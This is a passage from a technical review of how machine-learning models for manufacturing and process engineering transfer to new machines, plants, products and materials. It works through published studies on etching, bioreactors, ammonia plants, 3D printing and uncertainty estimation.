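| Model trained only on the newer machine | 0.128 |

Adversarial alignment removed most of the error, but the aligned model was no more accurate than one trained on data from the newer machine. The figure of 0.33 also overstates the benefit of alignment, because the model that produced it received partly mismatched inputs. The first component of one machine may not describe the same physical quantity as the first component of the other.

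Each test used about 4,800 training wafers from the newer machine, and the aligners began by learning from pairs of wafers with similar measured thicknesses, so the result doesn't show that alignment saves measurements. The factory gains a way to compare machines and has one predictor to maintain instead of two. An engineer can convert the curves of a good wafer from the older machine and see which of the newer machine's sensors deviate from them.

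### Fine-tuning and choosing which wafers to measure

If a factory can measure only a few wafers, the choice of wafers may matter. *Improving Virtual Metrology Predictions via Parameter-Based Transfer Learning and Active Learning* (January 2026) tested this on Seagate data from nine combinations of process stage, measurement type and factory. The method trains a random forest on plentiful source data, then uses a limited number of labelled target wafers to adjust the decision trees without changing their structure.

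The next step, called active learning, chooses more wafers to measure. For each unmeasured wafer, it calculates the variance of the trees' predictions. If three trees predict 98, 100 and 102 for one wafer, the variance is 2.7, and if they predict 80, 100 and 120 for another, it is 267. The factory measures the second wafer, adds it to the training data and retrains the forest.

After fine-tuning and then active learning, the root mean squared error was a median of 63% lower than that of models trained only on the target, and the mean absolute error was 79% lower. But the published errors suggest that the gain came from fine-tuning, which alone lowered the root mean squared error by a median of 80%. Active learning then raised it in six of the nine cases. The most uncertain wafers may have been unusual ones that gave the forest little information about the rest. The study doesn't compare active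 learning with measuring the same number of wafers at random, which would be the natural test, and it doesn't report how many wafers were labelled.

Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the three models do not seem to have been tested on the same wafers. The standard deviation of the test outcomes equals RMSE/√(1 − R²), where RMSE is the root mean squared error, so it should be the same for all three models if they shared a test set. In one case, it is 150 for the target-only model, 334 after fine-tuning and 200 after active learning. In another case, active learning raised both RMSE and R², which is impossible on a fixed set of wafers.

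The target-only models were also very weak, with a negative R² in all nine cases. In the worst case, R² was −92 and the mean absolute error was 1,338, almost as large as the root mean squared error of 1,346, so nearly every prediction was wrong by about the same amount. A random forest predicts averages of its training outcomes, so the training wafers must have had very different values from the test wafers. Transfer probably helped in most of the nine cases, but the improvement would have looked smaller against a stronger baseline.

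### Placing a new cell culture among old ones

Drug makers grow living cells in bioreactors to produce therapeutic proteins, and each new product needs its own experiments. Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, explain why labelled data are scarce. Every run is slow and expensive, and skilled staff must take samples by hand to measure quantities such as cell concentration. Companies also move products between sites, which leaves few runs at each. Sensors produce large amounts of data, however, so a dataset can have far more inputs than runs.

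Runs on earlier products could help, but only if the model can tell which of those products resemble the new one. Hutter, von Stosch and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge transfer across cell lines using Hybrid Gaussian Process models*, let the model learn this from the data. They gave each product a position in a three-dimensional space, called its embedding. A Gaussian process predicts how fast each concentration in the reactor changes, and gives more weight to past observations that resemble the current one. The similarity of two observations is the similarity of their process conditions multiplied by

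exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two products' embeddings. Products 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.88, so the model shares nearly all their information, while products 3 apart have a similarity of 0.01. Training chooses the positions that make the observed data most probable, and a few runs on a new product are enough to place it.

The usual alternative to embeddings gives each product its own yes-or-no input, with one adjustable number γ for how unusual the product is. The similarity of two products is then exp(−γ₁ − γ₂). Suppose products A and B are alike but differ from a large group of other products, which all resemble each other. The γ values within the group must be close to zero, so A and B each need a γ of 3 to reduce their similarity to the group to 0.05. But the similarity between A and B is then exp(−6), or 0.002, although they are alike. Embeddings avoid this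 problem by placing A and B close together and far from the rest.

Hutter and colleagues tested the method on simulated cultures, with 16 runs on each of five old products and between 4 and 16 runs on a new one. They predicted 100 further runs on the new product and repeated the experiment with 150 different training sets. For titre, the concentration of the product, predictions using embeddings and four new runs were about as good as those using yes-or-no inputs and six new runs, or those using eight new runs and no old data (eight to twelve, according to the paper's conclusion). The embeddings also placed the new product closest to the two old products whose cells could also consume lactate, which makes biological sense.

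The advantage of the model with embeddings shrank as runs on the new product accumulated. At 16 runs, the model trained only on the new product predicted titre better.

These savings may be smaller in a real laboratory. In the simulation, all six products obeyed the same equations with different parameters, the measurement noise was small, and the old products had all gone through the same set of recipes. A real new product may differ from the old ones in ways that they don't differ from each other, and then no position in the space would describe it well.

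### Moving a model between plant layouts

Chemical plants that make the same substance can have their equipment in a different order. Theisen, Meesters and Schweidtmann (2025), in *Transferring Graph Neural Networks for Soft Sensor Modeling using Process Topologies*, simulated two such ammonia plants. In plant A, the gas passes through the reactor before a separator removes the liquid ammonia. In plant B, the feed joins the gas leaving the reactor, and the mixture passes through the separator before the reactor. An ordinary neural network requires a fixed list of inputs, so it can't switch between plants with different equipment and sensors.

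A graph network can, because its input is a diagram of the plant. Each piece of equipment is a point, each stream of material is an arrow between points, and each sensor's readings are attached to the point or arrow where the sensor sits. The network updates its description of each point using those of the neighbouring points and connecting streams. It applies the same learned rule at every point, so the diagram can have any size. A second network then combines the descriptions from several time steps to predict the ammonia concentration in the product.

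Theisen and colleagues trained the network on plant A and tested it on plant B without retraining, which gave a root mean squared error of 0.975. They had scaled the concentrations to a standard deviation of 1, so if that scaling fits plant B's test data, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. They regard the result as significant because a network trained from scratch needed 46 labelled points from plant B to match it, but this also means that the network trained from scratch had learned almost nothing useful from those points.

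Fine-tuning gave better evidence of transfer. With 51 labelled points from plant B, the pretrained network reached an error of 0.763, compared with 0.978 for one trained from scratch. Without retraining, the pretrained network had consistently predicted too little ammonia, even when the plant was steady. Fine-tuning reduced this offset, but the predictions still missed some of the changes over time. The study doesn't test simply adding a constant to the original predictions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that would have provided.

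The 51 labelled points may also contain less information than 51 labels from a real plant. The simulation recorded a value every 36 seconds, so 51 consecutive points would cover only about half an hour. A plant that sends a few samples a day to a laboratory would take weeks to collect as many labels, but they would cover more varied conditions.

The advantage over training from scratch was 19% with 1 or 11 labelled points and 23–24% with 21 to 51. It did not shrink as labelled points were added, unlike in the cell cultures, probably because the plant model trained from scratch was still too inaccurate to catch up. With a full training set from plant B, the advantage would probably have shrunk, as it did for the etching machines with thousands of labelled wafers and for most of the pretrained battery networks that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned.

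### When old data make predictions worse

With a single labelled point from plant B, the fine-tuned network did worse than it had with none. Theisen and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the point. One measurement isn't enough to tell whether an error comes from a lasting difference between the plants or a momentary fluctuation, and fine-tuning could adjust many parameters to fit it. Negative transfer usually refers to a different comparison, in which the transferred model does worse than one trained on the target alone.

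A simple case shows when this happens. Suppose an engineer wants to know the average yield of a new product. There are n runs on it and N runs on an old product whose true average differs by b. Individual runs of either product scatter around their average with a variance of s². Using only the new runs gives an expected squared error of s²/n. Averaging all the runs together reduces the scatter but adds a bias, and this gives a smaller error only if

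b² < s²(1/n + 1/N)

The right-hand side shrinks as new runs accumulate, so old data that helped at first can later do harm. The table lists the squared errors in units of s² for 80 old runs and a difference b of half a standard deviation. The last column gives the error under the best possible weighting of the old and new averages, which requires knowing b.

| New runs | New runs only | All runs averaged equally | Best weights |
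|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

With one new run, averaging the old and new data together removes about three quarters of the error from using the new run alone. With four new runs it makes almost no difference, and with 16 it triples the error. The best weights never make the estimate worse than using the new runs alone, so negative transfer in this example comes from giving the old data too much weight.

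Embeddings are one way to learn such weights, but Hutter and colleagues used the same embedding to predict titre and the concentrations of living cells, glucose, glutamine, lactate and ammonia. The last five affect one another, while titre has no effect on them. The researchers suspect that the embedding therefore mainly reflected how the cells grow and feed. Two products with similar cells can still yield different amounts of protein, and the model would then wrongly predict similar titres. The results for living cells support this explanation, because the embedding still predicted them better than the new product's data alone, even at 16 runs. The old runs therefore improved predictions of living cells but worsened those of titre. Hutter and colleagues suggest a separate embedding for titre, but they did not test it.

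Whether transfer looks harmful can also depend on the error measure. In one of the nine Seagate cases, fine-tuning raised the mean absolute error from 11.6 to 15.4 but lowered the root mean squared error from 161 to 119. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the adapted model made fewer very large errors but was less accurate on average. A factory might prefer it for catching badly processed wafers but not for making small adjustments after every wafer.

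Comparing the old and new data before pooling them is an obvious safeguard, but it needs more labels than it may seem. In the yield example, averaging all runs equally does harm when the true difference between the products exceeds one standard error of the measured difference. Engineers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real. With 80 old runs and a difference of half a standard deviation, averaging does harm from the fifth new run onwards, but the difference doesn't reach two standard errors until about the twentieth.

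## Tests of models with physical laws built in

Adaptation relies on measurements from the new setting, but an engineer can use physical laws before measuring anything. Four methods are common: combining the raw inputs into dimensionless numbers, putting learned parts inside a mechanistic model (one derived from physical or chemical laws), penalising a network during training for violating an equation, and calibrating a simulator to a few measurements.

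### Scaling up a stirred tank

The units in a dimensionless number cancel, so one value can describe both a small machine and a large one. Suppose liquid flows steadily through a well-stirred tank in which a dissolved substance reacts. Its concentration is c₀ in the feed and c in the tank. The residence time τ is the tank's volume divided by the flow rate. In a first-order reaction, the rate is kc, where k is the rate constant. The amount that enters minus the amount that leaves must equal the amount that reacts:

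c₀ − c = kτc

The conversion, or share of the substance that reacts, is then

1 − c/c₀ = Da/(1 + Da), where Da = kτ

Da is the Damköhler number, which compares the time the liquid spends in the tank with the time the reaction needs.

Suppose an engineer trains a model on small tanks with residence times of 1 to 10 s and rate constants of 0.1 to 1 per second. The production tank has a residence time of 100 s and a rate constant of 0.02 per second, both outside the training range. A model that copies the outcome of the closest training conditions, 10 s and 0.1 per second, predicts a conversion of 50%. But the Damköhler number (Da), which here is the residence time multiplied by the rate constant, ranges from 0.1 to 10 in the small tanks and is 2 in the production tank. A model whose only input is Da can therefore interpolate, and it predicts the correct 67%. It doesn't need the formula relating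 Da to conversion, because a small tank with 4 s and 0.5 per second has the same Da and the same conversion.

This is valid only if the flow is steady, the mixing is perfect, the reaction is first-order, the liquid's density is constant, and the rate constant applies at the tank's actual temperature. In the table, one of these assumptions fails in the production tank, but the recorded k and τ stay the same, so the model still predicts 67%.

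| Production tank | True conversion |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 67% |
| A fifth of the volume is stagnant | 62% |
| Heat from the reaction doubles the rate constant | 80% |
| Liquid passes through without mixing, as in a pipe | 86% |

If the rate were proportional to c², the conversion would depend on kc₀τ, and a model without the feed concentration c₀ as an input would fail whenever c₀ changed. Adding dimensionless inputs can relax some assumptions. For example, the ratio of mixing time to residence time would describe imperfect mixing, but the data from the small tanks would have to cover the production tank's ratio. In Shi's fluid simulations, the test Reynolds numbers were outside the training range, so the test would still have required extrapolation even with the Reynolds number as an input.

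### When the law stops holding

In the Arrhenius example, fitting the logarithm of the rate against inverse temperature recovered the true relative rate of 17.5 at 420 K from runs at 350 to 370 K. If the gas supply capped the relative rate at 10, the same fit would be 75% too high at 420 K. The training rates never exceed 2.53, so they contain no sign of the cap.

A gradual limit would show in the training data. Suppose the delays from reaction and supply add up, so that the inverse of the overall rate is the inverse of the reaction rate plus 1/10. The three training runs then give an apparent activation energy of about 43 kJ/mol instead of 50. The fit predicts a rate of 10.7 at 420 K, where the true value is 6.4, but a chemist who knew the reaction's activation energy would have reason to distrust the fit. A physical law extends a model's range only where the law holds, and the training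 data may not show where it fails.

### Learned parts in a mechanistic model

Sometimes an engineer knows part of the physics. In the tank, the material balance holds for any rate r:

c₀ − c = τr

Each run therefore gives the rate, (c₀ − c)/τ, and a learned model can predict it from the concentration and temperature. For a new tank, the engineer finds the concentration at which the predicted rate equals (c₀ − c)/τ. This hybrid model works for a reaction of any order, but the learned part still needs inputs within the range of its training data. If the production tank's rate constant is low because the tank runs cooler than any of the small ones, the learned part must extrapolate. The cell-culture model of Hutter and colleagues is also a hybrid, with a Gaussian process as its learned part.

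Physics can also be combined with a network more loosely, by giving the network a physical model's output as an extra input. *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing* (Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan, 2026; first published in 2020) compared this with other ways of using physics in networks for 3D-printed plastic parts. The networks predicted each part's porosity and how well its filaments had bonded, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists root mean squared errors on 19 test parts.

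| Network | 4 training parts | 20 training parts |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.101 | 0.025 |
| Physical model's output as an extra input | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Pretrained on 1,525 runs of the physical model | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| Penalties for impossible predictions | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.053 | 0.018 |

Giving the network the physical model's output as an extra input hardly helped, probably because the physical model calculates that output from inputs the network already has. Pretraining and penalties helped most when measurements were scarcest. With four parts, each nearly halved the error. With 20 parts, each lowered it by at most 0.005, about one standard deviation across repeated training runs.

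None of this tests transfer, because all the parts came from one printer and the training and test parts covered the same ranges of temperature and speed. The 39 parts also had only 20 combinations of settings, so some test parts may have shared their settings with training parts.

### Training on simpler equations

Many physical equations add up terms for separate processes, such as flow, diffusion and reaction. In *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) trained neural operators on both a full equation and a simplified version that omits some of its terms. Simplified equations take less computation to simulate. For two-dimensional fluid flow, one full simulation takes about as much computation as 24 simulations without pressure and viscosity. Ma and colleagues used about half of the computation meant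 for full simulations to run simplified ones instead, and compared the resulting network with one trained only on the full equation.

The networks then faced physical parameters or starting conditions outside their training range. The table lists normalised errors for Fourier neural operators.

| Equation and new condition | Familiar, full only | Familiar, with simplified | New, full only | New, with simplified |
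|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and reaction, diffusion ratio 100 instead of 5 | 0.0289 | 0.0231 | 0.0770 | 0.0538 |
| Two-dimensional flow, 5 times the viscosity | 0.0487 | 0.0175 | 0.0825 | 0.0222 |
| Three-dimensional flow, 10 times the viscosity | 0.0675 | 0.0481 | 0.0393 | 0.0329 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, strongly nonlinear start | 0.0037 | 0.0034 | 0.0200 | 0.0197 |

In two-dimensional flow, the simplified simulations lowered the error by 73% at the new viscosity and by 64% at the familiar one, so most of the gain was a general improvement in accuracy, with a smaller extra benefit at the new viscosity. The comparison networks for fluid flow and for diffusion and reaction learned from at most 16 full simulations, which left plenty of room to improve on them.

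Building in a simplified equation barely helped on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation when the new starting conditions made its nonlinear term important, probably because the simplified equation omits that term.

Ma and colleagues also tried using the saved computing budget for low-resolution simulations of the full equation. For diffusion and reaction with a transformer network, this gave lower errors than the simplified equation in all three tests. At a diffusion ratio of 100, the error was 0.0812 with low-resolution data, 0.0853 with the simplified equation and 0.1976 with neither. Much of the benefit in these tests may have come from having more data of any kind that takes little computing to produce. In two-dimensional flow, the simplified equation was clearly better than low-resolution data.

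### Recombining learned operators

In *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026) used the sum of terms when making predictions. They trained a system called DISCO on simulations that each contained a single process, such as pure diffusion. DISCO produces a small network, or operator, for each simulation, and these operators form a library. For a new system, the method takes 16 frames and searches for the combination of up to five operators that best reproduces them, without changing any weights.

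The method approximates two processes acting at once by applying the first operator for half a time step, the second for a whole step, and the first again for half a step. Combining operators can also extend a coefficient beyond its training range. Training included flow speeds up to 1, but applying two speed-1 operators in the same time step moves a pattern at a speed of 2. Five such operators could reach a speed of at most 5.

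Serrano and colleagues compared the search with the original DISCO and four other methods, all trained on the same data. The table lists errors relative to the true solution.

| What was new | Original DISCO | Best of the other four | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow combined with diffusion | 0.170 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Reaction combined with diffusion | 0.245 | 0.127 | 0.089 |
| Frictionless fluid combined with viscosity | 0.572 | 0.198 | 0.066 |
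| Nonlinear flow combined with diffusion | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| Flow speeds of 1 to 3 | 0.768 | 0.492 | 0.052 |
| Diffusion coefficients of 1 to 3 | 0.159 | 0.166 | 0.002 |

The search was the most accurate method on six of seven new combinations, four of which appear in the table. Its gains are among the largest in any controlled test of extrapolation, but they depend on training simulations that separate the processes. A factory can rarely run an etch with ion bombardment but no chemical reaction.

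The gains also depend on how the operators were trained. For the viscous fluid, Serrano and colleagues changed DISCO's training so that simulations known to obey the same equation could share an operator. Without this change, the search had an error of 0.563, almost the same as the original DISCO's. The physical structure helped only once the individual operators worked on unfamiliar starting conditions.

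The method fails when its library lacks a process that the system contains. Serrano and colleagues added a nonlinear flow term, absent from the library, to a system of flow and diffusion. As the term's strength rose from 0 to 1, the search's error rose from 0.055 to 0.797, close to the original DISCO's 0.817. The search also estimates physical coefficients from the operators it selects. Its estimate of the flow speed remained correct, but its estimate of the diffusion coefficient fell from 0.316 to 0.048, while the true value stayed at 0.3. The search had offset the missing term with too little diffusion, so one accurate coefficient did not show that the whole description was right.

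### Why a training penalty is not a guarantee

Physics-informed training usually minimises

error on the data + λ × average squared violation of the equation

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Arrhenius law, for example, implies that dk/dT = Ek/(RT²). A computer can calculate a network's slope at any temperature, so it can check this equation where nobody has measured a rate.

However, training checks the equation only at chosen points. If these all lie between 350 and 370 K, a model that matches the curve exactly in that range receives no penalty, whatever it predicts elsewhere. A model that continues in a straight line from 370 K would predict a rate of 8.1 at 420 K instead of 17.5. Adding points up to 420 K would correct this, but if the gas supply caps the rate at 10, the penalty would then train the model to follow the wrong law.

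Training also leaves small violations of the physical laws, and their effects can add up. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and decays according to dy/dt = −y. If a network satisfies dy/dt = −y + 0.01 instead, the violation is 1% of the initial rate. After five units of time the true value is 0.0067, but the network predicts 0.0167, about 2.5 times as much.

For models that propose chip layouts and recipes, *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (Banad and Sharif, 2026) makes the same distinction between penalties, which discourage violations, and suitable forms of output, which can make them impossible. For instance, a model that predicts A exp(−E/RT) with constant A and E obeys the Arrhenius law at every temperature, but its predictions can still be inaccurate. In the 3D-printing study, penalties removed all the measured violations from the networks' predictions but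 barely improved accuracy with 20 training parts.

### Predicting temperatures in new metals

In *Material-Agnostic Zero-Shot Thermal Inference for Metal Additive Manufacturing*, Lee and Jeong (2026) trained a network to predict the temperature in a metal plate while a laser moves across it, as in metal 3D printing. The inputs are the location, the time, and the metal's density, heat capacity and thermal conductivity. They used no temperature data and trained the network only by penalising departures from the heat equation, the heat-flow conditions at the surfaces and the starting temperature of 300 K. During training, the conductivity ranged from 3 to 50 watts per metre-kelvin.

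The network processes the metal's properties separately from location and time, then combines the two. Lee and Jeong compared it with an ordinary network that receives all the inputs together and with separate networks trained for each metal. The table gives errors relative to a numerical simulation, averaged over five training runs.

| Metal | Conductivity | Separate networks | Ordinary network | New network |
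|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium alloy | 6.7 | 6.19% | 7.59% | 2.71% |
| Nickel alloy | 11.4 | 6.09% | 6.12% | 2.18% |
| Stainless steel | 16 | 5.94% | 5.84% | 2.17% |
| Aluminium alloy | 150 | 4.25% | 3.25% | 1.75% |
| Copper | 401 | 1.63% | 14.38% | 0.69% |

The aluminium alloy and copper lie outside the training range, and copper's conductivity is eight times the range's upper limit. The new network was still more accurate on copper than networks trained specifically for it.

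The errors are percentages of absolute temperature, so even a poor prediction can have a small percentage error. The copper plate absorbs 600 joules during the scan, enough to warm it by about 72 K on average. Ignoring heat losses and assuming even heating, a prediction of 300 K everywhere would have an error of about 12%. The new network's error was far below that. The ordinary network's average error was above it, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 23.92 percentage points. One failed run could explain both the high average and the large standard deviation if the other four runs had errors of around 4%.

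Part of the method resembles predicting a dimensionless output. Lee and Jeong multiply the network's output by an estimate of the peak temperature rise from Rosenthal's formula, a classical result from welding, so the network can work with numbers of similar size for every metal. The estimate is inversely proportional to conductivity. Before a correction factor of 1.5, it is about 3,170 K for the titanium alloy and 53 K for copper. According to Lee and Jeong, the ordinary network differed only in its architecture, so this scaling alone can't explain the success on copper.

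The scaling did matter for the three metals inside the training range. Errors were 4.1–5.7% with the best of three fixed scales. When the scale was replaced by a rule that kept temperatures from falling below 300 K, training collapsed to solutions that left out the laser's heating, with errors of 23–39%. A plate that stays at 300 K satisfies the heat equation, the starting condition and the surface conditions everywhere except under the laser, so a network can satisfy the equations at nearly every point and still fail to predict the heating.

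The reference simulation treats the metal's properties as independent of temperature and leaves out melting. Rosenthal's formula predicts temperatures far above the titanium alloy's melting point, so these assumptions fail where a printing engineer most needs to know the temperature. The experiment is good evidence that a network can solve a known equation for new metals, but it did not compare the predictions with measurements from a real plate.

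### Calibrating an etching simulator

Calibration adjusts the uncertain parameters of a complete simulator until its results match measurements. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for the Bosch process, which makes deep trenches in silicon by alternating between etching and depositing a protective polymer. They adjusted eight parameters that set how many ions and neutral particles reach the surface at each stage. The measurements were trench depths and sidewall angles from electron-microscope images of cut samples.

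Jia and colleagues calibrated two recipes separately and tested each on eight further samples made with the same recipe.

| Recipe | Depth error, uncalibrated | Depth error, calibrated | Angle error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 2.5% | 0.85° |
| 2 | 81.7% | 0.8% | 0.83° |

The improvement is large partly because the uncalibrated simulator was so inaccurate. The study doesn't compare calibration with a model fitted directly to the measurements, but the published samples for recipe 1 allow a simple comparison. The 12 calibration samples included every number of etching cycles that appeared in the test, and only the width of the trench opening was new. Each test depth can be predicted from a straight line through the depths of the two calibration samples with the same number of cycles and the closest openings. The average error is 1.7%, lower than the calibrated simulator's.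 Always predicting the average angle of the calibration samples gives an error of 0.75°, also slightly lower than the simulator's.

The simulator could still be more useful elsewhere, because it predicts the whole shape of a trench and can simulate numbers of cycles that nobody has measured. The straight-line method would need another rule for those. But a test on familiar numbers of cycles doesn't measure that advantage. Jia and colleagues also didn't apply the parameters from one recipe to the other, which had a different etching pressure and gas flow, so an engineer with a new recipe would need new samples. In repeated tests on recipe 1, the average depth error was 4.35 micrometres after calibration with six samples, 0.59 with ten and 0.51 with 14.

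A good fit also doesn't show that the parameters are physically correct. In the tank example, a rate constant of 0.02 per second with no stagnant liquid gives the same conversion as 0.025 per second with a fifth of the volume stagnant. Measuring conversion at that temperature can't distinguish the two, even at other flow rates. If a new stirrer removes any stagnation, the first calibration predicts a conversion of 67% at a residence time of 100 s and the second predicts 71%.

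## Estimating the error before a model is used in a new setting

Before using a model in a new setting, an engineer can ask whether the input resembles the training data, how large the error will be, and which interval will contain the outcome with a stated probability. Resemblance alone does not determine the error, since a model may be exactly right about a recipe unlike any in its training data and badly wrong about a familiar one.

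### Applicability domains

Chemists who predict the properties of molecules call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain, and materials scientists use the term too. The simplest version accepts an input if each of its values lies within the range of the training data. This misses unfamiliar combinations, such as a long, hot recipe in a factory that has always run its hot recipes briefly. The Mahalanobis distance d allows for such correlations. For two settings,

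d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

where a and b are the distances of the settings from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is their correlation. Suppose temperature and duration have a correlation of −0.9. A recipe 1.5 standard deviations hotter and shorter than average has a distance of 1.5, while one that is equally hot but 1.5 standard deviations longer has a distance of 6.7.

Density tests instead measure how many training items lie nearby. If a factory has run only at 350 and 400 K, a recipe at 375 K is exactly average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero even though the density of training data there is close to zero. Density is hard to estimate with many inputs, so chemists often use the average distance to the nearest few training items.

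Linear models have their own measure, called leverage. For a straight line fitted to n temperatures with mean x̄, the leverage of a new temperature x is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Modelers commonly distrust predictions whose leverage exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of runs. In the Arrhenius example, with runs at 350, 360 and 370 K, the limit is 2. The straight line has a leverage of 18 at 420 K, and its prediction there is far too low. The logarithmic fit is exact at 420 K, but its leverage of 14 also exceeds the limit. Leverage is high for both fits because both extrapolate, and it doesn't show which of them has the right form.

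Distance also depends on which inputs the engineer includes. As with the proxy A-distance, an irrelevant sensor can make every wafer from a new chamber look unfamiliar. This may be one reason distance predicts error inconsistently, as it did for the simulations of hot rolling and the heatsink.

### Familiar inputs and wrong predictions

The opposite failure is more dangerous because it gives no warning. In the Arrhenius example, a reading of 360 K from the second chamber's faulty thermometer is at the centre of the training data, where leverage is lowest, but the first chamber's formula predicts a rate about a fifth too low. No test based on the recorded inputs alone can detect this, because the first chamber produces the same input when it works properly.

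An engineer should use a model's applicability domain only to reject predictions, because finding that an input is inside the domain rules out only some kinds of failure. If the input is outside, the engineer has a reason to measure.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process tries to estimate the size of the error as well. It assumes that outcomes at similar inputs are correlated, often with a correlation of

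c = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

for inputs a distance d apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Before any measurement, every outcome has a standard deviation of s. One exact measurement at a distance d reduces this to s√(1 − c²). With a length scale of 10 K, the standard deviation is 0.47s at 5 K from the measurement, 0.80s at 10 K and practically s at 30 K.

The standard deviation thus grows with distance from the data, but it can never exceed s, which is normally estimated from the source data. The three training rates in the Arrhenius example have a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.77. A Gaussian process with those values and a length scale of 10 K would predict 1.71 ± 0.77 at 420 K. The true rate, 17.5, is about 20 standard deviations away. The standard deviation has reached its maximum, which correctly indicates that there are no relevant data near 420 K, but using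 s as the possible error there assumes that rates vary as little at 420 K as they do below 370 K.

Once s and ℓ are fixed, the standard deviation depends only on the inputs, so the miscalibrated chamber gets the same small standard deviation as the original one. Grouped data cause a similar problem. Amirabgir and colleagues used a reference standard deviation of about 87 units of gain for familiar recipes. This is close to the spread within a run (83) but well below the spread of all their wafers (122), probably because the model could tell past runs apart by their recipes. If the recipe had no real predictive value, a 90% interval that assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 87 units would contain only about 76% of wafers from new runs.

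### Ensemble disagreement

Another estimate comes from training several models on resampled data or from different random starts and comparing their predictions. If fₘ is the prediction of one model, f̄ the average prediction and y the outcome, then

average of (fₘ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₘ − f̄)²

The last term is the disagreement. It can't be larger than the average squared error of the individual models, so strong disagreement proves that at least some of them are wrong. But the models may all share the same error, so weak disagreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

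This happens, for example, in a random forest whose decision trees each learn from a random resample of the three Arrhenius runs. Above 370 K, a fully grown tree predicts the rate of the hottest run in its resample, whatever the temperature. The trees' predictions therefore have the same mean (2.2) and standard deviation (0.5) at 420 K as at 370 K, although the mean's error rises from 0.3 to 15.3.

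Neural networks' predictions usually differ more as they extrapolate, since each network continues at its own slope. But if several networks fitted the training range well and had slopes of 0.10 to 0.12 per kelvin at its edge, they would predict rates between 7.5 and 8.5 at 420 K, less than half the true value. This range reflects chance differences in training and doesn't include the error from curvature that none of the networks capture.

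### Predicting a neural operator's error at each frequency

For one class of models, the error follows exactly from the input. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, trained a model to solve Poisson's equation, which gives, for instance, the steady temperature of a plate from the heat supplied at each point. Any such input is a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The exact solution multiplies wave i by 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ grows with the square of the wave's spatial frequency. The model multiplies the wave by a learned value h(λᵢ) instead. If the wave has strength fᵢ in the input, the squared error in the slope of the solution is

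Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² fᵢ²

Suppose the model multiplies a broad wave with λ = 4 by 0.24 instead of 0.25, and a fine wave with λ = 100 by 0.02 instead of 0.01. If the input contains the broad wave at strength 10 and the fine wave at strength 1, the error is 0.22 in the energy norm, which weights each wave's squared error by λ. Swapping the strengths raises the error to 1.00, although the input is the same size and the model hasn't changed. An average of the model's accuracy over all frequencies would miss this difference.

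Dong and Cheng trained on inputs with frequencies up to 12. When they shifted the test inputs towards low or high frequencies within that range, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 1.000 with the actual errors. This mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the formula is an identity. When they added frequencies up to 28, the part of the formula for familiar frequencies had a correlation of only 0.31 with the error. The strength of the unfamiliar frequencies, which measures how far an input lies outside the training range, had a correlation of 0.94. A cruder measure, the average frequency of the familiar part, had correlations between −0.10 and 0.02 in three further tests, so the usefulness of distance as a warning depends on how it is measured.

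The method needs the true multipliers 1/λᵢ, though not the solution for the new input. Anyone who has these multipliers can solve this equation directly, as Dong and Cheng did to get their reference solutions. No such list of multipliers exists for an etch process with nonlinear reactions, because waves of different frequencies affect each other.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guaranteed probability of containing the outcome, called its coverage. According to Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the approach in the 1990s. In its simplest form, an engineer fits a model on one part of the data and calculates its absolute errors on n other items, the calibration set. For a coverage of 1 − α, the engineer sorts these errors, takes the one at position

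⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. With 99 calibration wafers and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 1.4 nanometres, every interval is the prediction ± 1.4 nanometres.

The guarantee requires the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any error distribution, although a poor model has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

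Conformal prediction can also use the standard deviations predicted by a Gaussian process or an ensemble. The engineer divides each calibration error by the standard deviation predicted for that item, sorts the ratios, and takes the one at the position required for the chosen coverage. Multiplying this ratio by the standard deviation for the new item sets the width of its interval. The intervals are then wider where the model predicts larger errors, and the calibration corrects standard deviations that are too small overall.

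Coverage is an average over all items. If 80% of wafers follow an easy recipe and 20% a hard one, intervals that contain every outcome for the easy recipe and half the outcomes for the hard one have 90% coverage. They would be inadequate for an engineer who cares only about the hard recipe.

### Weighting for covariate shift

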